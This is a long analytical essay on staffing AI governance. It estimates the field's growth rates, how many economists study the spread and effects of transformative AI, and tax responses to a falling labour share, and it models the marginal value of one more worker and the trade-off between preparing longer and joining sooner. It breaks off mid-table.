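Neither article shows how anyone arrived at these figures, and Obernolte admitted in June that nobody could know exactly what the centre would need. The figures are still more relevant than the climate comparison, because they concern work a government has already decided to do. One can also check a claim that the European unit is short of about 110 people, for example by counting the safety reports it reads and leaves unread each month.

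### How fast the field is growing

The growth figures are less reliable than the headcounts. McAleese estimates 100 FTEs in 2022 and 500 in 2025, which implies growth of 71 per cent a year, but he reports a fitted rate of about 30 per cent. His data can also produce a much lower figure.

| Basis | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar profiles, 45 in 2022 to 300 in 2025 | 88% | 1.1 years |
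| Original estimates, 100 in 2022 to 500 in 2025 | 71% | 1.3 years |
| McAleese's fitted growth, 2010 to 2025 | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Organisations in the 2025 table, 2022 to 2025 | 18% | 4.1 years |

The annual growth rate of 71 per cent is too high because the later list has wider coverage. Organisations that existed by the end of 2022 account for 294 of the 489 FTEs in the 2025 table. McAleese assumes that they have always had as many staff as they do now, so his newer method implies 294 FTEs in 2022, almost three times what he estimated at the time. Growth from 294 to 489 is only 18 per cent a year.

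That last rate is probably too low, for the opposite reason. It assumes that each organisation's staff numbers stay constant, so the field grows only when someone founds a new organisation. GovAI could have tripled in size since 2022 without changing the result.

McAleese fitted a straight line, which adds the same number of people every year and so has no constant percentage growth rate. His 30 per cent figure matches the average annual growth from 10 FTEs in 2010 to 489 in 2025, which may be how he calculated it. The 10 are DeepMind's governance staff in the year the company was founded. In reply to a reader, he accepted that his figure for DeepMind's technical staff in 2010 was probably too high, and the governance figure must be too high as well. If DeepMind had had one governance employee that year instead of ten, the same calculation would give 51 per cent.

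The field has clearly grown, probably by between 18 and 71 per cent a year, but the data don't allow a much narrower estimate. Recruitment was healthy in 2025, when GovAI had a record 74 people in its three-month fellowships. They amount to only 18.5 FTEs over the year, but if all 74 had gone on to full-time governance jobs, they would have supplied about half of the 150 newcomers that a field of 500 needs to grow by 30 per cent.

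Growing at 30 per cent a year, the field doubles in about 2.6 years. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles about eight times in that period, so models can complete tasks roughly 256 times as long. Even at the slower rate of one doubling every seven months, it doubles four or five times.

This contrast is suggestive at best, because nothing connects the two rates. Nobody thinks that governing an AI with a 256-hour horizon takes 256 times as many people as governing one with a one-hour horizon. Staff may also get more done with AI's help, so their output could grow faster than the headcount.

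Some governance work becomes more expensive as AI improves. METR pays people to attempt its tasks and times them, so each attempt at a month-long task costs about 80 times as much as an attempt at a two-hour one. Testers who want to keep measuring the most capable models this way will need more money or a cheaper method, regardless of how many people write laws.

The governance workforce is better compared with the workforce building more capable AI, which one reader of McAleese's study estimated was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year. If that estimate is right, a governance field that grows by 30 per cent a year roughly keeps up. If governance grows by only 18 per cent a year and the builders by 35 per cent, the number of builders for each person in governance doubles in a little over five years.

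## How many people study how AI spreads through the economy

The case for moving people into this work also claims that too few researchers study how AI spreads through the economy. Nobody seems to have counted these researchers. The available figures count papers, authors or signatures, and they look large or tiny depending on which of two subjects they cover.

Some researchers study how people and firms use AI now and what effects it has. Bick and Blandin's surveys for Brookings are one example. Another is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an employment study revised in August 2026. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a research centre, the study found no widespread displacement, but the employment gap for young workers in jobs exposed to AI had widened to 19 per cent.

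The other subject is what would happen if AI could do most of the work people are now paid to do. Economists call AI that capable "transformative AI". They can't survey firms that use it, because it doesn't exist yet, so they mostly build models of how it would change wages, profits or tax revenue.

### Research on today's AI

*Mapping the Landscape of the Economics of AI Literature*, by Hampton and colleagues, sorts more than 4,600 academic papers on the economics of AI by topic and reports that research is concentrated on supply chains, labour markets and large language models. An earlier poster on the project, *Mapping the AI literature* by Poquiz and Hampton (2025), found that uses of AI in human resources made up the largest share of published studies. *Artificial Intelligence in Economics Research*, by Bahoo, Goodell and colleagues (2025), defines the field differently and reviews 2,231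 articles from 1990 to November 2024. Some of those articles use AI as a tool, for example to make predictions, and do not study its diffusion.

Neither study reports how many researchers wrote these papers. If each of the 4,600 papers had two authors, there would be 9,200 authorships, which would come from 9,200 people if everyone wrote one paper, or from 1,840 if everyone wrote five. The number of researchers is therefore probably in the thousands. But many of them presumably wrote about AI once or twice and spend most of their time on something else, so their full-time equivalent must be much lower. This headcount is therefore not comparable to McAleese's 500 full-time equivalents in governance, and it doesn't show that diffusion is well staffed.

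A large literature can also miss what governments need. Hampton and colleagues compared the papers with national AI strategies and laws and found little research on how to measure growth from AI, which industrial policies work, or how risk-based regulation affects the economy. Comunale and Manera similarly found in *The Economic Impacts and the Regulation of AI* that regulation has mostly dealt with topics academics haven't explored. The EU's AI Act is risk-based, so officials who wanted to know the cost of postponing its high-risk duties by a year would have had little research to consult.

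### Claims that hardly anyone studies transformative AI

In *Economists, mobilize*, Joel Becker (joelbkr), a former economist who works at METR, calls the field "shallow" and accuses academia of "dropping the ball". He starts from an argument by his colleague Tom Cunningham, who sees a more than 10 per cent chance that AI will outperform people on virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years. Cunningham thinks economists should treat this as urgently as the Second World War or COVID. Becker adds that basic questions remain unanswered and that economists could quickly contribute at the frontier.

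Becker doesn't say how many people study how AI spreads through the economy. He is also recruiting for the kind of research his own employer does, though he thinks much of it falls "embarrassingly short" of what it should be.

His essay only weakly supports the claim that diffusion needs more people studying it, because he ranks the topic low. His top questions are how soon AI could sharply speed up AI research, how soon superintelligence might follow, and what policy should do about both. He considers labour and diffusion central only where they affect what the leading AI companies can produce, and he doesn't prioritize studies of "yesterday's AI".

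In an online review of the literature from April 2026, a physicist guessed that fewer than a dozen economists take transformative AI seriously. He had read some of the main papers and written to several economists, but he gave no list or method. One reader replied that the guess was wrong by orders of magnitude. Another agreed that it was too low but thought the subject was still niche.

### What the conference volume and the statement show

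The guess of a dozen is too low even for a single book. In their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise sixteen studies from a September 2025 conference held by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. They name 28 authors, not counting the unnamed co-authors of two of the studies.

The studies cover a wide range of questions. Ben Jones finds that even with unlimited machine intelligence, progress would have to wait for physical experiments, regulators' approval and people's willingness to adopt new products, so diffusion would still matter in an economy with transformative AI. Chad Jones estimates that it would probably be worth spending more than 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similar catastrophe. His baseline estimate is about 16 per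 cent.

But some of the 28 authors may have written one chapter and gone back to their usual work, rather than studying the subject steadily. The organisers asked them to "suspend disbelief", assume that transformative AI exists, and work out what it would mean for their own field. At least one study is largely about today's workforce. In it, Manning and Aguirre identify 7.2 million American workers who are highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt.

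The three editors also published *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), which sets out nine "Grand Challenges" for economists: how transformative AI affects growth, innovation, well-being and the flow of information; who receives the income and who makes the decisions; how economic power shifts between countries; how dangerous the technology is; and what happens during the transition. By April 2026, the economics database RePEc listed only three works that cited the agenda, and Korinek had co-written one of them. This is only a weak sign of low activity, because RePEc misses many citations and the agenda was new.

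In July 2026, Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham organised a public statement. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Two days later, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) put the number at nearly 2,000. The signatories warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and they call for more research and for new policies and institutions.

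Many economists take the possibility seriously enough to sign the statement, but signing takes much less effort than working on the issue. The statement says only that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years. Daron Acemoglu signed it, although his earlier paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* predicted a small effect over a decade. The signatories also include computer scientists and executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

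A reasonable guess is that a few dozen economists have published on transformative AI and that several hundred follow the subject. Nobody has established how many work on it full time.

Several institutions now support this work. The Sloan Foundation and Microsoft fund the NBER initiative behind the conference, and Stanford's lab runs a programme on transformative AI. The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that works on sharing the gains from AI, held a workshop in Washington for more than 40 people from economics, technology and public policy, according to its *Brief #13*. In April 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco invited Korinek to give a talk, *The Economics of Transformative AI*. But the same few people are involved in many of these efforts. Korinek, for example, co-edited the volume and co-wrote its study of taxation. He also co-wrote the agenda and helped organise the statement.

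### Why the field is small

One reason is that economists find it hard to accept the premise even for the sake of argument. Cunningham's notes on two workshops, one of them the NBER's at Stanford on 18 and 19 September 2025, describe economists resisting it. For example, an economist asked what would happen to wages if machines could do all mental work might reply that firms adopt new technology slowly, which may well be true but answers a question about today's AI.

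Cunningham had the same difficulty. In a draft essay, *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), he admits that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can.

Publishing is another obstacle. Journal reviewers can check the data from an experiment on how a chatbot affects office workers, but a model of an economy without workers produces no data to check. A guide for economists, *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, adds that economists like to study trade-offs, so papers on extreme outcomes such as an existential catastrophe might be difficult to publish. A researcher who needs publications to get a permanent post therefore has good reason to study a topic like AI in customer service instead.

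Reputation may matter too. Becker says he knows tenured professors at top-ten departments who privately agree with him. He hopes for a "preference cascade", in which each person who speaks up makes it easier for others to do so. The jump from 200 signatures to nearly 2,000 looks a bit like one, though press coverage could also explain it.

Economists' attitudes may already have been softening. Wang and Ge (2026), in *Are Economists Open to AI?*, analysed 1.25 million posts from an anonymous forum for economists. Discussions of AI research were less open than others, but they became more open over time, with a marked shift around 2018. Anonymous posters may not represent the profession, and the study covers AI research in general, so it is only indirect evidence of attitudes to transformative AI.

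Many economists also disagree with the forecast. A month before the statement, the *Wall Street Journal* asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three gains (beSpacific, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Someone who thinks transformative AI is very unlikely isn't neglecting it by working on something else. Carnegie Endowment (2026) sorts the most credible views on AI and jobs into three loose groups and notes that they depend on several things nobody can predict well, including how fast AI spreads and how easily it can replace workers.

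Some of the researchers have left universities, so a count of academics would miss them. Becker observes that many of the most influential researchers on the economics of AI used to be academic economists. Cunningham is at METR, and Korinek is at Anthropic while on leave from his university. They may have better access to data there, but a government that wants advice on how to tax AI companies might prefer someone who doesn't work for one.

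### A worked question: how to tax and share income if labour's share falls

Labour's share is the part of national income that goes to workers. Suppose it is now 60 per cent, and that the government taxes wages at 25 per cent and income from capital, such as profits and rents, at 15 per cent. If labour's share is *s*, revenue as a fraction of national income is

0.25*s* + 0.15(1 − *s*) = 0.15 + 0.1*s*

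The table shows what happens if the share falls, and how much the economy would have to grow to make up for it.

| Labour's share | Revenue as a share of income | Growth that restores revenue | Growth that restores total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21% | – | – |
| 45% | 19.5% | 8% | 33% |
| 30% | 18% | 17% | 100% |

The tax rates are invented, but any system that taxes capital as well as labour produces the same pattern, in which revenue recovers long before wages do. A finance ministry that watched only its revenue could conclude that all was well while workers were much poorer. The table also leaves out the extra benefits the ministry would have to pay.

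Some economic models describe where AI could take the economy. In Restrepo's study for the NBER volume, wages may converge to the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income approaches zero even though people still have some economic role. This is a long-run result, so a ministry can't use it to work out which year to prepare for.

Korinek and Lockwood study the tax system. According to Agrawal and colleagues' summary, they propose that the government first shift from taxing labour to taxing consumption, and later tax autonomous AI systems directly. An advantage of a consumption tax is that it applies whether the money spent came from a wage or from a data centre. If people spend 80 per cent of national income, a rate of 26.25 per cent raises the same 21 per cent of national income as before.

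But the advantage depends on people spending the money. If income moves to wealthy owners who save more of it, and consumption falls to 70 per cent, the same rate raises only 18.4 per cent, which is less than the old taxes would raise with labour's share at 45 per cent.

For the second stage, Korinek and Lockwood derive a formula in which the best tax rate on AI depends on how people weigh consumption now against consumption later, not on how productive the AI is. They also analyse taxes on robots and computing power. But a ministry would still have to turn these ideas into a bill, because NBER guidelines don't allow the volume to recommend policies.

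Governments could also try to influence which technologies companies develop. In slides for the Bank of England, Korinek presents a result from a paper with Joseph Stiglitz: when redistribution is costly, it makes sense to also steer technology towards uses that raise the lowest earners' incomes. Steering becomes less effective as labour's role in the economy declines, so it has to start early to help much.

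The measures closest to use come from a company, Anthropic. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, the company proposes wage insurance and capital accounts now, and wider unemployment insurance if joblessness reaches recession levels. Wage insurance makes up part of the difference in pay when someone loses a job and takes a worse-paid one. Capital accounts give people investments, so they receive some of the income that moves from labour to capital. Basic-income-style payments and new tax bases would follow only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels.

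These triggers could miss the problem in the table. If everyone kept their jobs but total wages fell by a quarter, unemployment wouldn't rise and neither of the later tiers would start. Leaving new taxes until last also means designing them during a crisis, even though tax laws take time to write and more time to bring in money. Anthropic has an interest here, since it would presumably be one of the companies paying these taxes.

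The data are also weak. Coyle and Poquiz argue in the NBER volume that GDP statistics miss free digital services and improvements in quality, so official figures may show the change late or distort it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has a project on economic indicators for AI. A government could introduce wage insurance today and start drafting a consumption tax, but the research doesn't yet show when to switch or provide a tested rate for a tax on AI systems.

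### Poorer countries and public services

According to the guide for economists, the effects of AI on the economies of low-income countries "seem particularly neglected". The guide states that this isn't based on a full literature review, and it cites several papers on the subject, including a 2022 paper on whether AI will cause a "great divergence" between countries. Poorer countries have usually caught up by offering cheap labour. The concern is that they will lose this advantage if AI can replace that labour, and they have little capital to fall back on.

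In the NBER volume, Athey and Morton describe a "double harm" to countries that import AI. For example, a country's call centres might close because foreign companies use AI instead. Its workers would lose their wages, and its remaining firms would have to buy AI from a few foreign suppliers that can charge high prices. The country can then end up worse off even if AI raises productivity. The tax plan above wouldn't help much, because the profits are in another country.

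Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust writes about such cross-border effects in a Stanford collection, according to Project Liberty's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"*. But much of the evidence is about rich countries. Even a World Bank paper on labour demand that cites Brynjolfsson and colleagues uses American job adverts. Nobody appears to have counted the people who study AI's spread in poorer countries.

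There doesn't seem to be one for public administration either. Going by their editors' summaries, none of the sixteen NBER studies is mainly about how governments themselves adopt AI, and the topic isn't one of the nine challenges. Scholars of law and public administration do study it, but counts of economics papers would miss many of them. The gap also matters for economic policy, because to tax autonomous AI systems, a tax office would have to be able to tell them from ordinary software.

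## What one more person adds, and whether they are ready in time

Marginal value is the difference that one more person makes. It could be large or almost zero in a field of 500 people, so a field's small size alone doesn't show that newcomers matter.

People who compare causes often estimate marginal value with the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. The funder Coefficient Giving created it, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives it exact definitions. (80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers.) Marginal value is the product of three quantities:

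- importance, the good done for each percentage of the problem solved
- tractability, the percentage of the problem solved for each percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness, the percentage increase in resources that one more person brings

The percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra person. One more person increases a workforce of 500 by 0.2 per cent and a workforce of 50,000 by 0.002 per cent. If the problems the two workforces address are equally important and tractable, that person does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field.

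Tractability stays the same as a field grows only if returns are logarithmic, which means that every doubling of the workforce achieves the same amount. If N people work in a field, their total benefit is then

B(N) = a + k ln N

where a and k are constants. The derivative is k/N, so the marginal value of a person is proportional to 1/N. Going from 500 people to 1,000 achieves as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, although the second step takes twice as many people.

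Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argues that in any area with many different problems, progress grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent, because people take the best opportunities first. He applies this to research and to lobbying for a range of related policy changes. Some data fit, such as the number of new drugs approved in the United States, which has grown roughly linearly while spending on drug research has grown exponentially. But none of his examples measures lobbying, and he describes the law only as a good first approximation.

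### Choosing between governance and technical safety

McAleese estimates that 500 people work in governance and 600 in technical safety. By those estimates, a newcomer to governance adds 600/500, or 1.2, times as much as a newcomer to technical safety. This 20% advantage is smaller than the uncertainty in the headcounts. If 1,000 people work in governance, a newcomer adds two thirds more in technical safety than in governance.

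Other factors vary far more than headcount. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points stand for a tenfold difference, so a 20 per cent difference is worth only 0.16 points. It also estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that the framework gives too little weight to people's individual traits, and here that is plainly right. A 20 per cent difference in headcount is no reason for a lawyer who could write a good liability bill to retrain as a machine learning engineer, or for an engineer to retrain as a lawyer.

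A narrow definition can also make any field look neglected. Suppose only 50 of the 500 people in governance work on AI-enabled biological weapons. A newcomer would increase that group by 2 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent for the whole field, but would be working on a smaller problem. If that problem accounts for a tenth of what governance could achieve, the two effects cancel. For this reason, 80,000 Hours warns that importance and neglectedness have to refer to the same problem.

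### When the 1/N rule fails

*Against neglectedness* also argues that the framework doesn't apply to projects where progress does little good until the work is complete. An international ban on large training runs might be like this. It requires both an agreement between states and a way to verify compliance, and neither prevents anything without the other. In such a project, the last few people could add far more than the first few hundred.

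The 1/N rule can still hold in this case if nobody knows how many people the project needs. Suppose it needs M people, and each doubling between 100 and 10,000 is equally likely to contain M. With N people at work, the chance of success is ln(N/100)/ln(100), so one more person raises it by 1/(N ln 100). That is about 0.04 percentage points when N is 500 and half that when N is 1,000. But if the project clearly needs at least 5,000 people, the 501st adds nothing unless thousands more follow.

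80,000 Hours thinks returns might rise at very small scales, though more likely within organisations than across a whole problem. A think tank with three researchers might well gain more from hiring someone to run the office than it did from its third researcher. Returns can also diminish more slowly in young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites a study which found that the number of first-rate contributors to a scientific field grew with the square root of the total number of contributors in new fields, and logarithmically in mature ones. Under a square-root rule, growth from 500 people to 1,000 cuts the value of a newcomer by 29 per cent rather than by half, and the advantage of governance over technical safety shrinks to about 10 per cent.

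Extra people also add little when something else is holding up the work. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in May 2026, the organisation's co-founder Benjamin Todd said that METR had about 30 excellent projects but enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter. METR needs people, but it also needs money to pay for computing power and to hire technical staff who could earn huge salaries at AI companies.

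If funding fixes the number of jobs, an extra applicant doesn't add an extra worker. Todd says many of these jobs attract a lot of applicants for each place. Someone who gets a job and does it 10 per cent better than the runner-up would have adds only a tenth of a job, though the runner-up may also do something else useful. Access to officials is limited in a similar way, because a tenth briefing paper on the same bill doesn't give an official more time to read.

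When the field is short of money or access, some newcomers can still help by raising money, building support among voters or taking jobs inside government. But these shortages make the total headcount a poor guide to which newcomers the field needs.

The formula k/N also cannot be negative, whereas some advocacy does harm. In Leicht's account of California's SB 1047, for example, the campaign for the bill helped unite its opponents. Todd concedes in 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon* that it is extremely hard to know whether one's work makes things better or worse. If a newcomer's work has a 60 per cent chance of helping and a 40 per cent chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is a fifth of what it would be if it always helped.

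Newcomers can reduce this risk by consulting experienced campaigners before they start something public, or by choosing work less likely to provoke opposition, such as testing models. They can't eliminate it, and avoiding crowded fields doesn't reliably prevent it, because even two people promoting a bad bill can do a lot of damage.

A field may also be small because people have good reasons to stay away. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two thirds of ill health worldwide. Few research institutes try to prevent it, partly because many scientists think this would be very hard. Neglect is therefore a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons.

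Some of the reasons so few people work on AI governance seem to have little to do with the work's value. Most of the benefits of a safety rule go to people who don't pay for the work behind it, including people in other countries and future generations, while companies can pay lobbyists to protect their profits. The field has also had some success, since California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, though Congress hasn't.

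*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* partly supports choosing a problem because few people work on it. It argues that most problems differ in tractability by no more than a factor of 100, unless returns are far from logarithmic or nobody has a feasible plan. That rules out dismissing a problem as a million times harder than another just because it looks difficult. But a factor of 100 is still far larger than a fifth, so anyone who chooses governance because few people do it also needs a view about whether governance can work.

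### Being ready before the window closes

The 1/N rule assumes a newcomer is useful from the first day. Suppose instead that someone needs L years of preparation and the window lasts T years. They then have T − L useful years, or none if L is longer than T.

Nobody knows T, so take three possibilities: 2 years with a probability of 30 per cent, 5 years with 40 per cent, and 15 years with 30 per cent. Someone who is ready in six months can expect

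0.3 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 14.5 = 6.6 useful years.

Someone who needs three years can expect

0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 4.4 useful years.

If three years of training make a person more than 1.5 times as effective, the training is worth the delay.

This calculation assumes that a year of work is worth the same whether the window is short or long. We could assume instead that the total influence available is fixed and spread evenly over the window. Someone ready in six months would then have access to 75 per cent of that influence in a two-year window, 90 per cent in a five-year window and 97 per cent in a fifteen-year window, or about 88 per cent on average. Someone ready in three years would have access to 0, 40 and 80 per cent, or 40 per cent on average. Training would therefore have to make a person about 2.2 times as effective to make up for the delay.

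The second assumption favours people who are already trained because it assigns more influence to each year of a short window. Each year of a two-year window holds half of the total influence, compared with a fifteenth in the longest window. Someone who misses the two-year window loses about 8 per cent of the expected useful years under the first assumption, but 30 per cent of the expected influence under the second.

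Whether a longer window increases the total influence available depends on the work. A first federal statute on frontier AI will have one set of definitions, whether Congress writes them in two years or in fifteen, so the total influence available is roughly fixed. But for testing and incident investigation the total grows, because a longer window brings more new models and more incidents.

Crowding strengthens the case for starting soon. If the field grows by 30 per cent a year and returns are logarithmic, the value of a person's work falls by 23 per cent a year. The table adds this case and a ten-year preparation period. The multiple after each figure is how many times as effective someone must be after the longer training to match a person who is ready in six months.

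| Assumption | Ready in 6 months | Ready in 3 years | Ready in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year is worth the same | 6.6 years | 4.4 years (1.5×) | 1.5 years (4.4×) |
| Total influence is fixed | 88% | 40% (2.2×) | 10% (8.8×) |
| Each year is worth less as the field grows | 2.2 years at today's value | 0.8 years (2.9×) | 0.06 years (37×) |

The bottom row probably overstates the effect of crowding. In it, the field grows about fiftyfold in fifteen years, and AI would presumably create more work for the newcomers in that time. If the field grew 18 per cent a year instead, three years of training would have to make someone 2.2 times as effective rather than 2.9.

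The result also depends on the invented probabilities. If the chances of the three windows were 60, 30 and 10 per cent, three years of training would have to roughly double a person's effectiveness under the first assumption and quadruple it under the second. The example also assumes that people contribute nothing while they learn, which underestimates those who learn on the job.

### What career advisers recommend

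80,000 Hours has emphasized urgency more since 2025. When it announced that it would focus more on AGI, it wrote of a "window of opportunity to influence AGI, before laws and norms are set in place". That window closes when the rules are set, so no one can tell from forecasts of AGI's arrival when it will close.

*Why AGI could be here soon* suggests that people who already have some work experience spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and meeting people in the field, then apply for jobs. Most beginners would first need one to three years to build skills. Its rule of thumb is that people under 24 should focus more on learning, people over 30 should use the skills they have, and those in between could do either.

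According to the same guide, a year of preparation is probably worthwhile if it makes someone 30 per cent more productive. In the example above, being ready in a year and a half instead of six months cuts the expected useful years from 6.6 to 5.6. The extra year has to raise productivity by 18 per cent to make up for that, so a 30 per cent gain is more than enough. But if total influence is fixed, the expected share falls from 88 to 63 per cent, and the gain needed is 40 per cent, which is more than 30. Todd has a longer period in mind, because he expects unusually good opportunities to continue for one to ten years after AGI arrives.

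By the May 2026 interview, several people with good forecasting records had told him there was about a 10 per cent chance that AI would start automating AI research that year. He still advised most people not to act as if only the next three years mattered. He described three scenarios: AGI by about 2030, an automated AI researcher only in the early 2030s, and a plateau of perhaps several decades. Some people argue for planning around the first scenario because it's the most dangerous and the world is least prepared for it. But a student who has just started college can do little by 2029, while someone who has spent ten years rising through government might have 10 or even 100 times as much influence as a new graduate.

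Todd compromises by aiming for a date somewhat later than the shortest forecasts. A person's ability rises over time while the leverage of their work falls, and he puts the best year where the two curves cross. Strictly, ability multiplied by leverage is highest when ability stops growing faster, in percentage terms, than leverage falls. If crowding cuts leverage by 23 per cent a year, ability has to grow by 30 per cent a year to offset it, which is plausible early in a career and much less plausible at 45.

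Even ten years of preparation could be worthwhile on Todd's figures, because a tenfold gain in influence exceeds the 4.4 and 8.8 in the table, though it is well below 37. But his figures are guesses, and he is comparing an influential official with a new graduate. Someone who took a policy job after six months would also gain influence over the next ten years, so the real advantage of waiting is smaller.

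In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord makes the fullest case for work that takes years to produce results. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 per cent interval that runs from 3 years to 100. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect and sees a one in five chance that transformative AI comes sooner, so a book keeps about 80 per cent of its value. Other options, such as a PhD, a new research field or a career in a large organisation, take five to ten years to produce results. When one of these would otherwise be someone's best option, he guesses that it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that it comes too late.

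The 80 per cent figure measures the chance of being ready in time, which can overstate how much value survives. In the example above, someone who trains for three years has a 70 per cent chance of finishing before the window closes. But the training leaves only 62 per cent of the useful years that someone ready today would have, and 40 per cent of a fixed total. Ord also notes that the field is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the risk of being late.

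Ord's examples are successes from a time when there turned out to be years to spare. For example, about ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. We don't hear as much about the fields that never got going. Still, Ord wants only some of the community's projects to be ones that pay off late, and he worries that the community may already be betting too heavily on a short window.

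If the window is long, people will also be using their skills in a different world. Ord mentions different leading companies, a different government and possibly double-digit unemployment. So it's probably better to learn how regulators inspect a company than to become an expert on one draft bill. He also warns that a long wait could make ideas about AI risk look discredited, so newcomers have reason not to stake their reputations on a predicted date.

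The evidence on how long preparation takes is mostly anecdotal. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* is a first-person account by someone who expected to need several years but had a policy job three months after leaving software engineering, and who cautions that this may not apply to anyone else. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* describes Kate, who joined a nonprofit straight from university and soon reached a limit on how far she could advance. She returned to the corporate sector for several years and thinks she would have been ahead if she had started there.

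Someone who gets a job in three months may still need longer to become useful, particularly in work that depends on officials' trust. 80,000 Hours also has an interest in the answer, since it exists to help people change careers, and Todd was promoting a book.

Todd's and Ord's advice conflicts less than it seems to. A 40-year-old privacy lawyer can be ready in months and would gain little from another degree, so she should probably apply now. A 19-year-old student gives up little by finishing a degree. The difficult cases are people in their twenties who could do modest work now or better work in three years. For them, a junior post at a regulator has a clear advantage over full-time study, because it lets them do some useful work if the window is short and build experience if it's long.

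### If AI does the junior work

Training is worthwhile only if the skills stay useful. Junior policy researchers spend much of their time searching, summarising and drafting. AI can already do a good deal of this work, as RAND's largely AI-drafted review of AGI forecasts shows.

Kinder (2026) argues in *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* that this threatens the usual way of training knowledge workers. Employers have paid juniors to do routine tasks while they gained expertise, and that arrangement won't last if AI does the tasks. McKinsey's *Rethinking early-career talent in the agentic organization* reports no broad evidence of mass displacement yet, but some early signs that the first step of some careers is disappearing. Neither is specifically about policy research.

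Using AI for part of a job needn't reduce demand for the people who do it. Todd points out that radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images. If AI makes a third of a job three times as fast, output per person rises by about 29 per cent, since 1/(2/3 + 1/9) is about 1.29. Even if that third took no time, output would rise by only 50 per cent. An employer might respond by hiring more people, because each now achieves more for the same salary.

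But Todd also warns that the share of a job AI can do could grow quickly. If it starts at 0.5 per cent and rises eightfold a year, it reaches 4 per cent in the second year, 32 per cent in the third, and nearly everything in the fourth. A student who started a three-year course when the share was 4 per cent would graduate into a profession where AI could do nearly all the work. This extrapolation assumes that the last parts of a job are no harder to automate than the first, which seems unlikely for policy work, given how poorly models did when METR asked them to design evaluations.

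AI also changes what N means. Suppose it doubles the output of all 500 people in governance, so the field produces as much as 1,000 people did before. Each unit of work then adds half as much, but a newcomer with the same tools produces twice as many units, so they add as much as they would have without AI. This no longer holds if organisations with hardly any staff can buy research from AI agents, because N can then grow without anyone joining.

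More research may not help much. An August 2026 Carnegie Endowment essay notes that think tanks arose when specialised content was scarce, and that AI has now made such content easy to produce. Its author expects that think tanks may publish less in future and still do their job well. ORF Middle East wants them to become curators, conveners and trusted arbiters, and cites a warning that researchers who rely on AI may produce more while understanding less. The argument about scarcity is sound, because officials have no more time to read than before, though think tanks have an obvious interest in concluding that they are still needed.

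All this makes it less valuable to spend three years learning to write literature reviews, and more valuable to know which question matters to a committee or to notice that a fluent draft has misread a statute, at least until AI can do these things reliably. Todd expects people with such skills to direct hundreds of digital workers, which would make experience more valuable.

People usually learn to judge a draft by writing bad ones and having someone correct them. If employers stop hiring juniors, L gets longer for everyone who isn't already trained. A beginner should therefore give more weight to close supervision and contact with officials than to how much a job lets them publish. Replacing juniors with AI does the field little harm if the window lasts two years, but if it lasts fifteen, employers that didn't hire juniors in 2026 will lack senior staff in the 2030s.

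## Which kinds of governance work are short of people

Someone who wants to work on AI governance can do research, campaign for laws, or join a government or a company's policy team. People in the field disagree most about how many newcomers should do research and how many should campaign. Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, counted about 3.6 governance researchers for each policy advocate in the United States, and he thinks advocates should outnumber researchers.

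### The case for advocacy

In his series *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe argues that good policy ideas don't spread or become law unless somebody promotes them. He sorts governance work by how far it is from what he sees as the goal, changing AI developers' incentives. Legislators, regulators and judges can change them directly. Advocates are one step away because they try to persuade those officials. People who draft bills for the advocates are two steps away, people who comment on someone else's proposal are three, and people who write general papers about AI's risks are four. A paper on where to set a compute threshold achieves little unless someone puts a threshold in a bill, someone else promotes the bill, and a politician listens.

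Green-Lowe adds that supporting work is worth more when there are more people to support. For example, a group of 1,000 builders benefits from a full-time surveyor, because a better layout saves land for hundreds of houses. But if there are only two builders, making one a surveyor leaves only one to build. He thinks American advocates, who number fewer than 60, can't use the output of 200 researchers. He would move as many researchers as possible into advocacy and keep perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the field on drafting.

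A simple formula shows what this argument assumes. Let A be the number of advocates and R the number of researchers, and suppose that progress is

P = A^α × R^(1 − α)

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of advocacy. One more advocate is then worth [α/(1 − α)] × (R/A) times as much as one more researcher. With 3.6 researchers per advocate, this gives:

| Weight of advocacy (α) | Value of an extra advocate relative to an extra researcher | Best ratio of advocates to researchers |
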